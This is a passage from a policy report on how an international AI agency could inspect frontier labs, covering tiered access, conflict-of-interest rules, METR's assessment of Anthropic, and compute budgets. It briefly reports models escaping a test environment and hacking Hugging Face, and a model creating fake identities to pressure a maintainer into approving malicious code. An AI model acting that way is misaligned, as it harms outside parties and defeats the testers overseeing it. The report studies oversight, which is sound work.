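Tiered access would restrict most secrets to a few people. All staff might read the final report on a model, a smaller group might test the model before release, and a handful might examine the weights or the company's security plans. If the host country had to clear that handful, it would in effect choose them, and nobody else on the staff could check their work. Other governments would then have to trust the host's choice of inspectors.

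The UN Security Council faced this problem in December 2002, when Iraq delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. The five permanent members, all nuclear powers, received the full text. The ten elected members received a version without the sensitive technical details, and Syria, one of the ten, protested. The cuts were justified because the full text could have helped someone build a bomb, but they meant that ten governments had to judge Iraq's honesty from an edited document. An AI agency could reduce this problem by always giving top-tier clearance to someone from a country that is neither the host nor its main rival.

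Rival states could also inspect each other **in joint teams**. Argentina and Brazil, which both once had secret nuclear programmes, have done something similar since 1991 through a shared agency that sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. A draft AI treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would pair American and Chinese inspectors. When the inspectors in such a team agree, their findings are easy to believe, since neither side has any reason to cover for the other. But joint teams show a country's secrets to the rival that most wants them, and American and Chinese labs have much more to lose commercially than the Argentine and Brazilian nuclear programmes did. One inspector could also block an embarrassing finding, so each should be free to report separately.

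**Examination on the developer's premises** lets the agency see more while taking less information away. In 2004, Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to protect their design. After months of talks, the IAEA accepted an arrangement that let it check the uranium without a full view of the machines. An AI lab could similarly let evaluators run their tests in a locked room on the lab's own computers and take out only agreed results.

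The agency loses some expertise this way. Two evaluators in a locked room cannot easily ask a biologist at headquarters about a strange answer, and colleagues cannot repeat the test later. The lab might also record the evaluators' test questions. The agency would need at least a right to return and control over the records of each session.

**Non-disclosure duties with penalties** let the agency use more of its staff's expertise, since they do not limit what staff can see. But they are weaker than they appear, because officials of international bodies are usually immune from prosecution for their official acts. The head of the OPCW can discipline a leaker and, in serious cases, waive that immunity, but the OPCW itself is not liable for the harm. An AI treaty could go further and require the agency's head to waive immunity when there is good evidence of a deliberate leak, and the leaker's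 home country to prosecute, as Euratom's members must.

Such penalties would deter an engineer tempted to sell a training method to another company. They would do little against a government's spy, because that government would be unlikely to prosecute someone for delivering a secret it had asked for. Broad secrecy laws could also frighten honest staff, because a government that disliked a finding might accuse its own national of revealing too much. The treaty should therefore define secrets narrowly and state explicitly that reporting a danger to the governing body is never a leak.

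The least bad way to examine the weights and security plans of an American or Chinese lab is probably to send a small team from several countries to do it on site. Joint American and Chinese teams make more sense for counting and inspecting chips, where each side can check the other without learning how its models work.

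## Managing conflicts of interest and moves to and from AI companies

An engineer whom every government trusts may still own part of the lab under inspection, or hope to work there next year. Most people who understand frontier models come from a few companies and may well return to them, so the agency can't avoid conflicts of interest by hiring only people without industry ties. It would need rules for managing these conflicts, and the UN's current rules wouldn't cover most of the agency's engineers.

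### The risks and the tools

An evaluator may judge a former employer's model too leniently out of loyalty, or because they helped to build it. The usual tool is recusal, which means the evaluator does no work on that company for a set time. Staff have to disclose past jobs, shareholdings and close relatives' employers so that managers know about any conflicts and can give the work to someone else.

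Favours to a future employer are harder to catch, because an evaluator can start hoping for a job offer long before there is anything to disclose. The agency can require staff to report job talks with a company at once, and can then take them off that company's work. A cooling-off period, during which former staff may not join a company they examined, also weakens the motive, since a company has less reason to reward a favour a year later.

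An evaluator who owns shares in an AI company has a direct stake in the result of the company's evaluation. Selling the shares (divestment) ends the conflict. In a blind trust, a trustee manages the holdings without telling the owner what they are. This is weaker than divestment, because an engineer who puts in shares of one lab knows what the trust contains until the trustee sells them. Shares in rival labs are also a problem, because a damaging finding about one company may help its competitors.

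Requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies does not protect secrets. A lifelong duty of secrecy is hard to enforce, but a cooling-off period before staff can join an AI company helps, because much of what an evaluator knew about an unreleased model would be out of date after a year. Knowledge of an unfixed weakness in a lab's security would still be valuable, however.

### Existing rules

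| Body | While in post | After leaving | Penalty after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretariat | Yearly financial disclosure by directors and procurement staff | Procurement staff only: one-year ban on jobs with suppliers they dealt with, two-year ban on contacts about their old work | Note on file against rehiring; supplier may lose its registration |
| IAEA (Statute) | No outside instructions; no disclosure of industrial secrets | No cooling-off period in the Statute | None in the Statute |
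| European Commission | No interests in companies under its authority that could impair independence | Staff report new jobs for two years; senior officials normally may not lobby former colleagues for one | Disciplinary action, which can reduce a pension |
| UK government | Staff declare relevant interests | Top officials need approval for any new job for two years | Few legal penalties |
| US government | A crime to work on matters affecting one's own finances | Lifetime ban on representing others in specific matters one handled | Fines or prison |

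The United Nations' *Post-employment restrictions* (2006) apply to anyone substantially involved in purchasing, from drafting specifications to auditing contracts, during their last three years of service. According to the staff guide *Financial disclosure*, the UN's disclosure programme covers procurement staff and everyone at grade D-1 or above. A P-4 engineer who tested models but had no role in purchasing would normally fall outside both. An AI agency that simply adopted these rules would control the person who ordered its computers more strictly than the person who decided whether a model was dangerous.

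The Commission's rules apply more widely. Under the EU's Staff Regulations, it can forbid an official who leaves from taking a job that relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the Commission's interests. It has 30 working days to decide, and if it doesn't reply in that time, the job is treated as approved.

American law mostly restricts what former officials may do in a new job, not where they may work. It also bars current officials from handling any matter that would affect a company with which they are negotiating employment.

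The UK government's *Business appointment rules for Crown servants* require the most senior officials to apply before accepting any job within two years of leaving office. The rules cover officials at every level, but departments handle the vast majority of applications themselves (Stuart, 2025, *Advising on exits*). A department that wants a lab's cooperation may therefore decide whether one of its own engineers can work there.

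### Enforcing the rules after someone leaves

An international agency loses most of its power over people when they resign. The UN can put a note in a former official's file, which matters to someone who wants another UN job but probably not to an engineer on a lab salary. Its power to drop the supplier that hired the official is more useful, because the UN can still penalize the company. Frontier labs may sell nothing to an AI agency, so an AI treaty would need a different penalty. It could require member states to fine a lab that hired an evaluator too soon after they left the agency.

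National courts could enforce a ban on former officials taking certain jobs only if national law contained it, so the treaty would first have to require states to pass such a law. The immunity of international officials covers their official acts, so it would not normally protect someone who broke that law by taking a new job. An employment contract alone may not be enough, since California, where several labs are based, does not enforce most agreements that restrict whom people can work for.

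Britain's experience shows the risk of relying on advice. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) reviewed the later jobs of ministers and top officials but could not punish them. *Revolving-doors shakeup* (Markson, 2025) reports that its former chair, Eric Pickles, told MPs it was "next to useless". The government closed it in October 2025 and divided its work between the Civil Service Commission and an adviser on ministerial standards (UK government, *ACOBA's closure*, 2025). Former ministers who seriously break the rules now have to repay any severance (Particle.news, *UK Scraps Acoba Watchdog and Unveils Ethics and Integrity Commission*).

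The agency could use money in a similar way without going to court. It could pay former evaluators a monthly allowance during the cooling-off period and stop paying anyone who joined a lab early. The allowance would also address the fair complaint that an unpaid ban punishes people for having taken a public job.

### Recent moves between governments and labs

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025. She had overseen agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Kelly is now head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. US law did not stop her from joining a company whose models her institute had tested, but it would probably bar her for life from representing Anthropic to the government over that testing agreement.

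Rishi Sunak, who had announced the UK institute as British prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic in 2025. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) set conditions for two years from the day he left office. He had left 14 months earlier, so only about ten months remained. He could not lobby or contact the government for Anthropic or advise on bids for public contracts, and his role had to stay within strategy, economics and geopolitics. Sunak said he would give the pay to charity. His former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, had already sought ACOBA's advice on a job in Anthropic's external affairs team.

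The lobbying ban is a standard British condition that wasn't designed for AI. The Cabinet Office's *Business appointment rules advice, October to December 2025* (2026) records the same ban, with less than six months left to run, for a former government adviser who joined a water company. The ban protects ministers from pressure by former colleagues, but it would do little to stop an engineer from taking a rival's secrets to a new employer without ever contacting the government.

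Matt Clifford's case tested whether recusal can work for the chair of a public agency. Clifford chaired ARIA, which funds high-risk research, and had helped set up the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. On 31 July 2026 officials learned that he planned to join Anthropic, and in August they agreed that he could keep both jobs if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit the company, according to a letter to Parliament by the science minister, McDonald (2026). The appointment became public on 2 September. Two days later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair called the appointment a clear conflict and asked whether any conflict was too serious for recusal. Clifford decided on 6 September to step down.

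The government let Matt Clifford stay as ARIA chair until 6 November to allow an orderly handover, under stricter conditions. ARIA could not form new partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the ministry every two weeks. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that nobody had accused him of acting improperly and that ARIA was already an Anthropic customer. Recusal was bound to be awkward for a chair who also represented a supplier to governments. An engineer with a conflict of interest can hand a test to a colleague, but the head of an AI agency would have to stay out of much of its work. The agency should therefore forbid people in its top posts outright from holding jobs or shares in AI labs.

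People have also moved from AI companies into government. Jade Leung, formerly OpenAI's governance lead, became chief technology officer of the UK institute and, in August 2025, also the prime minister's AI adviser (Markson 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). In the United States, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the successor to the US institute, but replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall resigned about three months later (Axios 2026, *Scoop*). A lab researcher who stands to lose shares may hesitate to accept an appointment that can end so quickly.

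Some people leave public AI bodies for nonprofits or other government agencies rather than labs. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined the UK institute from Google DeepMind, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would leave to start a nonprofit. The institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). These are prominent people whose moves made news, so we can infer little from them about how often ordinary engineers move.

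### What the rules cost an engineer with $3 million in shares

Strict rules may keep out the people the agency most needs. In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, some of them staff of the Institute for Law & AI, examine how the US government could bring in outside AI specialists during a crisis. They write that people would be "loath to divest" for a short period of service, and that limits on later work could affect them long after that service ended. US ethics officials treat company shares as a possible conflict as soon as an employee receives them, even before they vest and the employee fully owns them.

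The report relies on legal analysis and interviews, and doesn't count how many people turned down a job for these reasons. It gives one example of how a rule can deter people beyond its terms. American law bars former officials from representing others in matters they handled, but the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tells its staff that they may not work on such matters at all after they return to the university, so a researcher might have to give up a whole project.

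Suppose an engineer joins the agency in Vienna at P-4 for three years, with take-home pay totaling about $447,000. The engineer has $3 million in unvested shares in an AI lab, which would vest evenly over the same three years. Suppose also that the agency examines five labs equally often. The table ignores tax and changes in the share price except where noted.

| Rule or arrangement | Cost to the engineer | Cost to the agency |
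|---|---|---|
| Resign and lose unvested shares | $3 million | Many candidates will decline |
| Keep shares, disclose them | Almost nothing | The conflict remains |
| Keep shares, recusal from the old lab | Almost nothing | A fifth of the engineer's testing work; a stake in findings about rivals |
| Keep shares, recusal from all labs | The most interesting work | All of the engineer's testing work |
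| Put shares in a blind trust | Fees | The conflict lasts until the shares vest and the trustee sells |
| Lab vests shares early, engineer sells | Tax at once; any later rise in price | A lab has done its future inspector a $3 million favour |
| One-year ban on lab jobs afterwards | A year of lab salary, and perhaps $1 million in new shares | About $149,000 if it pays the engineer for the year |
| Two-year ban on contacting the agency for a lab | Little | Little |

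The engineer's biggest cost comes from the lab's share plan rather than the agency's rules, because employees who resign usually lose their unvested shares. If the lab let the engineer's shares keep vesting during the time away, it would be paying the engineer $1 million a year, nearly seven times what the agency paid, and no agency could credibly let that person test the lab's models.

Having inspectors' lab equity vest early and then be sold is cleaner, but only if the lab cannot use early vesting to reward chosen inspectors. The treaty could require every lab to offer the same terms to anyone the agency hires. Under American rules, early vesting might count as forbidden outside pay for a regular official. Temporary "special government employees" are exempt, but that status is limited to people expected to serve no more than 130 days a year, which would not suit a full-time inspector.

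The agency could save recruits a lot of money by being flexible about starting dates. If the engineer's shares vested quarterly, each vesting would be worth $250,000, more than a year's take-home pay in Vienna. Some people will give up shares anyway. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher worried about AI safety, resigned two months before any of his would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But Coxon left in protest, and the agency can't rely on finding recruits willing to do that.

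A paid cooling-off year looks affordable by comparison. If an agency had 200 technical posts and a seven-year limit on service, and a tenth of its staff quit each year before reaching that limit, it would lose about 40 people a year. If half of them wanted to join labs, paying each a year's P-4 salary would cost about $3 million annually. One year seems sensible for evaluators, because a longer ban would protect few additional secrets and deter more recruits.

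### Whether the revolving door weakens regulators

Research on other regulators shows that staff moves to industry can do both harm and good. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) examines 336 lawyers at the SEC, the US securities regulator, and their work on 284 accounting cases. On the whole, lawyers who later joined private firms had pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps because a tough record showed their skill to future employers.

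*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found the opposite among American patent examiners, who granted more patents to firms that later hired them and were also more lenient toward other prospective employers. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) similarly found that credit analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs.

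An AI evaluator's work is closer to that of a patent examiner or credit analyst than to that of the SEC lawyers, who argued their cases in court, where other firms could see how good they were. Evaluators, examiners and analysts judge a particular company's product mostly out of public view, and can be lenient without anyone noticing. This suggests that the agency should publish evaluators' methods and names where security allows, so that finding a serious flaw helps their careers. When an evaluator leaves for a lab, the agency should also have a second evaluator repeat some of their tests. American law already requires credit-rating agencies to review an analyst's recent work in similar cases.

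Industry experience is still valuable because someone who has trained a large model is more likely to notice when a lab's explanation makes no sense. A ban on hiring from labs would deprive the agency of much of that knowledge. The evidence supports checking these hires' work more strongly than it supports excluding them.

### Company employees in national delegations

Staff rules do not cover the delegates who vote on the agency's decisions, because each government chooses its own. At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, some delegates work for industry. InfluenceMap, a research group, reported in *Corporate Capture of the International Maritime Organization* (2017) that 31% of national delegations at a then-recent environment committee meeting included representatives of business interests. Staff of the private company that runs the Marshall Islands'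 ship registry have represented the country at the IMO.

ICAO's founding convention lets delegates to its assembly bring technical advisers, who may take part in meetings but not vote. An AI agency could make the same distinction. An engineer from an AI lab could advise a delegation or the secretariat, but should not cast a country's vote on a compute threshold.

An AI treaty could require governments to publish each delegate's employer and funding, and could bar anyone paid by a lab from voting or chairing a drafting group. Disclosure alone would not help a small country that has no AI specialists and accepts free advice from a company. The agency should pay for independent advisers for such countries.

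## Obtaining evidence, model access and computing power

Even an evaluator with no ties to any lab depends on the labs for evidence, because the companies under examination own the models, the training records and most of the large computers. A lab can therefore limit an agency's findings by limiting what the agency's staff see. METR, the nonprofit that produced the time-horizon figures, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic with the company's internal data. It published its conclusions in November, but Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

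### What each level of access can test

| Access | What the evaluator can do | Example of a claim to check |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Check the reasoning and arithmetic | "Our results support our conclusion" |
| Queries to the finished product | Run new tests through the ordinary interface | "The product refuses to help with weapons" |
| Queries without safety filters | Measure ability when the model does not refuse | "The model could not help even if our safeguards failed" |
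| Weights | Retrain the model and study its internal workings | "A thief could not easily bring out a dangerous ability" |
| Training data and logs | Reconstruct how the lab built and used the model | "This training run stayed below the threshold" |
| Staff interviews | Ask what the records mean and what they leave out | "AI is not yet doing much of our research" |

Published figures support only rough estimates. In July 2026 METR (2026) tried to estimate, without internal data, how much more productive AI had made Anthropic's researchers. If coding had taken half their time and AI multiplied their code output by eight, a standard economic formula gives a gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. The estimate fell to as little as 2.3 times if AI sped up unimportant code more than important code. METR also couldn't tell whether the new code was wordier than the old, but Anthropic's own data might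 have settled that question.

Querying a product shows how it responds, but a refusal is poor evidence of what the underlying model can do. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a virus may still be able to do so, and an attacker may find a wording that gets the answer. Evaluators therefore ask for a version without refusal training or the separate filters that block dangerous answers.

If the agency's staff have the model's weights, they can retrain the model on a few hundred examples to see whether a hidden ability emerges. They can also record the cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. An inspector can later compare this hash with that of the model on the lab's servers to confirm that the lab is selling the model the agency tested.

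Logs are most useful after something has gone wrong. According to Stan, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigator who could only query those models afterwards might never see the behaviour again. With the logs, the investigator could see what the models did, and the engineers who ran the test could explain why nobody stopped them.

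### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic allowed METR to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR was not paid, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free, mostly for data analysis. A list quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* also includes measurements from two stages of training and forecasts for a future model. As Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

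METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The public part of the argument uses an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, but other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

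Anthropic told METR when each model had become available to most employees, so METR could place models that the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones. With those extra data points, a lasting change of pace looked more likely than a single jump. An agency that tested only released models would not have had this evidence.

Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. Under the terms it describes, Anthropic could remove anything not already public, while METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether a finding depended on it. Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Not every assessment has to be redacted this heavily. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered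 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except what it noted in the text.

In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information either, because these were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. The risk of helping other developers is a serious reason not to publish the material, since faster AI research could worsen the problem METR was studying, but an agency could read it in confidence.

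METR also used its access to check what Anthropic had told the public in August. In its published risk report, the company wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

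That small difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models.

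This was the second time in 2026 that METR had found fault with such a report. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a staff survey. Both reviews found that the company had stated its conclusions more firmly than its evidence allowed, though neither accused it of lying. An agency's staff would have to be able to notice this kind of overstatement.

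Anthropic also kept control in less visible ways. It could decline individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might lead companies to refuse it access later. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

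Newer access terms for outside evaluators are better. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six-person team has company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up any veto over what the team publishes and may remove only material in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

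Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, works in a building that also hosts lab employees, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The last objection is the most damaging, because a bank cannot remove its examiners. More money and stricter conflict-of-interest rules could reduce the other two problems, and METR's criticism of two risk reports suggests that an evaluator on friendly terms with a lab can still be useful.

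### Legal powers and voluntary testing

The EU AI Office has powers that a company cannot revoke. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them, and fine providers that do not comply up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Under the AI Act, the Commission first asks for documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a risk affecting the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including source code.

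These powers are four months old, so there is little evidence of how labs respond to demands they dislike. The office would examine the largest companies in the field with a safety unit of about 40 people. It gets technical assistance from METR, which gets model access and free use of models from the labs, so the office still benefits from the labs' goodwill despite its legal powers.

The British and American institutes test models under voluntary agreements with the labs. A lab decides whether to take part, which version to provide and how long the testers have. Labs have reasons to cooperate, including free expertise and a better reputation, but the tests can produce embarrassing results. Bot Mutiny reports that in one test by the British institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, and that Anthropic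 acknowledged this. A lab that is in a hurry or has something to hide can refuse to be tested.

Labs have sometimes volunteered more access than a regulator would initially demand. METR got more from Anthropic than it had expected, including researchers' time to explain the numbers. A law can force a company to hand over logs, but it can't easily make the company's engineers helpful. An AI treaty should therefore set a minimum level of access that no lab can refuse, and let labs offer more.

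The minimum would have to cover models in internal use. Most of the EU's obligations for these models apply when they are put on the market, but Anthropic was already using the models that interested METR in its research before any release. If a treaty gave inspectors access only at release, a lab could keep its most capable model unreleased for months and use it to build the next one, and the agency would have no right to inspect it.

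### Taking samples or trusting the manufacturer

The IAEA takes its own samples instead of depending on a state's measurements. Its inspectors wipe surfaces in nuclear plants with small cloths that pick up microscopic particles, and they also take samples of the nuclear material. The agency analyses samples at its laboratories in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and also sends samples to national laboratories under code numbers so that the analysts do not know which country they came from.

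In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once. IAEA inspectors took samples at the site, and the analysis, some of it done in American laboratories, indicated that it had done so several times over a number of years. The inspectors could not have learned this from the declaration alone. The case also shows that an agency can use outside laboratories without losing its independence, provided its own staff collect the samples and other laboratories can repeat the analysis.

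Aviation regulators rely much more on the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised employees of aircraft companies to do certification work on its behalf, because it could never employ enough engineers to do it all itself. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this role. One 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

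The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published the findings of its investigation in 2020. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of the software and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. The company did not tell the FAA about the session, although some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the regulator knew of it. Boeing also quadrupled the distance the software could move the tail stabiliser without making the change clear to the FAA officials who needed to know.

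Delegation was only part of the cause. The FAA can delegate a routine strength test without much danger, but here it delegated work on a new safety-critical function and then lost track of how the function had changed. Boeing employed the people the FAA relied on, and in a 2016 company survey 39% of them reported feeling undue pressure. The committee also found that in some cases FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, so more information would not have fully solved the problem.

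Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. The law also limits what the FAA may delegate before reviewing the assumptions about how pilots will react. An AI agency could adopt both provisions. Labs would run the routine tests but would have to report any change to a model or its safeguards that could alter an earlier finding. The agency's own staff would test for the most dangerous abilities.

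### The cost of the agency's own computing

An AI agency's equivalent of Seibersdorf would be a computer cluster. The estimate below assumes 20 frontier models a year and a rental price of $3 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Rental prices vary, and every line except the first would change in proportion to them.

| Use | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models by query | 1,000 tasks per model, ten attempts each, $20 per attempt | $4 million |
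| Running models from their weights | 1,000 chips all year | $26 million |
| Retraining models to look for hidden abilities | 500 chips for a month per model | $22 million |
| Small training runs to track efficiency | Ten runs of 10^24 FLOP | $21 million |
| Total | | $73 million |

The agency could train small models to study how much capability a given amount of computation produces. It could not afford to check a lab's claims about a full-sized run by repeating it, so it would need the lab's logs. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours and costs $2.1 million. A run at Belfield's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cost a hundred times as much, about $210 million.

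The $73 million for computing is more than twice the combined take-home pay of 200 P-4 engineers in Vienna, so the founders should budget for it from the beginning. It is still little by the industry's standards. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, and the labs have expanded greatly since then. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, but that money pays for all its work, not only computing.

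Public computing programmes are already large enough to supply the estimated computing power. The estimate amounts to about 2,600 chips in constant use, roughly half of the 5,448 chips of the same generation in Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer in Bristol. JUPITER, a European machine in Germany, has about 24,000. A host government could lend the agency part of such a machine, but other members might worry about who else could see the tests.

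The most doubtful assumption is the cost of $20 per attempt. As models take on tasks that would take a person days, each attempt uses more computation, and an average cost of $200 would raise the total for query tests to $40 million.

### Choosing among the remedies

Legal access to models has to come before computing power, because the agency cannot test a model it cannot get. The treaty should oblige states to enforce this access through national law, with fines large enough to matter to a frontier lab. It should also let the agency show redacted evidence to a small, security-cleared group from its governing body, so that member states do not have to rely on the evaluators' word alone, as Byrne's committee must.

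With its own cluster, the agency could repeat tests and keep its questions secret from the labs, but storing model weights there would make it a target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and ran up a large bill, and in May others probed METR's systems for internal data. METR (2026) believes they reached nothing sensitive. An agency storing the weights of every leading model would attract far more capable thieves, including governments. Running and retraining models inside the labs would be safer, and would cut the agency's own computing bill by about two thirds, to $25 million.

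Outside evaluators can add skills that the agency lacks. Anthropic already works with SecureBio, Accenture and METR, but it chose them itself. If the agency chose the evaluators, paid them and moved them between labs every two or three years, an evaluator could criticise a company without fear of losing its next contract. Few organisations are qualified, though, so in some specialties there might be no replacement available.

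Duplicate tests protect against honest mistakes as well as leniency. Suppose each team has a probability p of missing a dangerous ability, and ρ measures how strongly their errors are correlated. The chance that both miss it is

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If p is 20% and the errors are unrelated, the chance falls to 4%. If the teams use similar prompts and tools, so that ρ is 0.5, it falls only to 12%. Repeating every query test in the estimate above would add only $4 million a year in computing, so the agency could afford a second team for each model. It should pick one that works differently from the first.

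## Using independent expert commissions to prepare rules

A second test team helps only if somebody knows what to test for, and an agency with 200 technical posts can't employ a specialist in everything. It might need a virologist for three weeks a year to judge a model's laboratory advice. Few virologists would give up a professorship for that, but some would join an expert commission. This is a standing group of outside specialists that prepares or reviews technical rules.

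Commission members continue to work elsewhere, so their knowledge stays current, but they also keep their other loyalties. How much those loyalties matter depends on who nominates and pays the members, whether they speak for themselves or for a government, and whether governments may edit what they write.

### ICAO's Air Navigation Commission

Nineteen aviation specialists prepare most of ICAO's technical rules. According to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*, states nominate them, ICAO's 36-member Council appoints them for three years, and they act independently of their states. Their independence is limited because ICAO's founding convention makes each state pay its own nominee, and a state that can't overrule its nominee can still nominate someone else for the next term.

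The commissioners meet far more often than most advisers. They usually hold three nine-week sessions a year, each including a three-week recess, for a total of about 18 working weeks. Technical panels write most of the drafts. The commissioners review a draft, ICAO sends it to states and international organisations for comment, and the commissioners review it again with the replies, according to *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels* by IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation. IFATCA adds that eight industry representatives may attend. This lets airlines and manufacturers, which have no seat on the commission, point out that a rule won't work.

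Since 1949 the Air Navigation Commission has recommended rules for 17 of the 19 annexes to ICAO's convention. The Council adopted the newest, Annex 19, on the commission's advice in 2013. The annex requires states and airlines to look for hazards systematically instead of waiting for accidents. After the commission finishes its work on a rule, the Council votes on it and states can object.

An AI agency's members could also share commission seats, as ICAO's do. In October 2026, eight European countries, including Austria and Switzerland, shared one commissioner, and seven Nordic and Baltic countries shared another. Sharing seats keeps the commission small enough to discuss a draft in detail, though African countries nominated only two of the 19 commissioners.

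### The Montreal Protocol's assessment panel

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a Technology and Economic Assessment Panel of 18 to 22 people. Its terms of reference are in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*. Governments nominate the members, and the treaty's annual meeting appoints them for up to four years at a time. About half the members should come from developing countries. Current government representatives may not serve, and members may not take instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups. Committees of about 20 people each, on subjects such as foams, do much of the detailed work.

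Governments cannot edit the committees' reports. The committees write by consensus and must record minority views. The panel can add its own comments, but it passes the reports on unaltered except for agreed factual corrections. In return, the panel stays out of policy and makes technical recommendations only when governments ask for them. It publishes a full assessment every four years and progress reports in between.

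For example, the treaty allowed laboratories to keep using banned substances, and in 1998 governments asked the panel to report every year on tests that no longer needed them. In 1999, after receiving the panel's findings, they agreed to end the exemption for three uses from 2002, including testing water for oil. An AI agency could give its commission a similar standing instruction, for instance to report every six months on which test methods are no longer adequate for current models.

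Members must disclose every year who funds their participation. The treaty's trust fund pays for travel for members from developing countries, while other members depend on their employers or governments. A member may keep a commercial secret but must then withdraw from all discussion of related topics, and three quarters of the panel can exclude a colleague from part of the work. The rules treat a pending job application as a conflict of interest, but not the possibility of applying. This is too lenient for AI, because a professor may be able to move to a lab within weeks.

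### The climate panel and line-by-line approval

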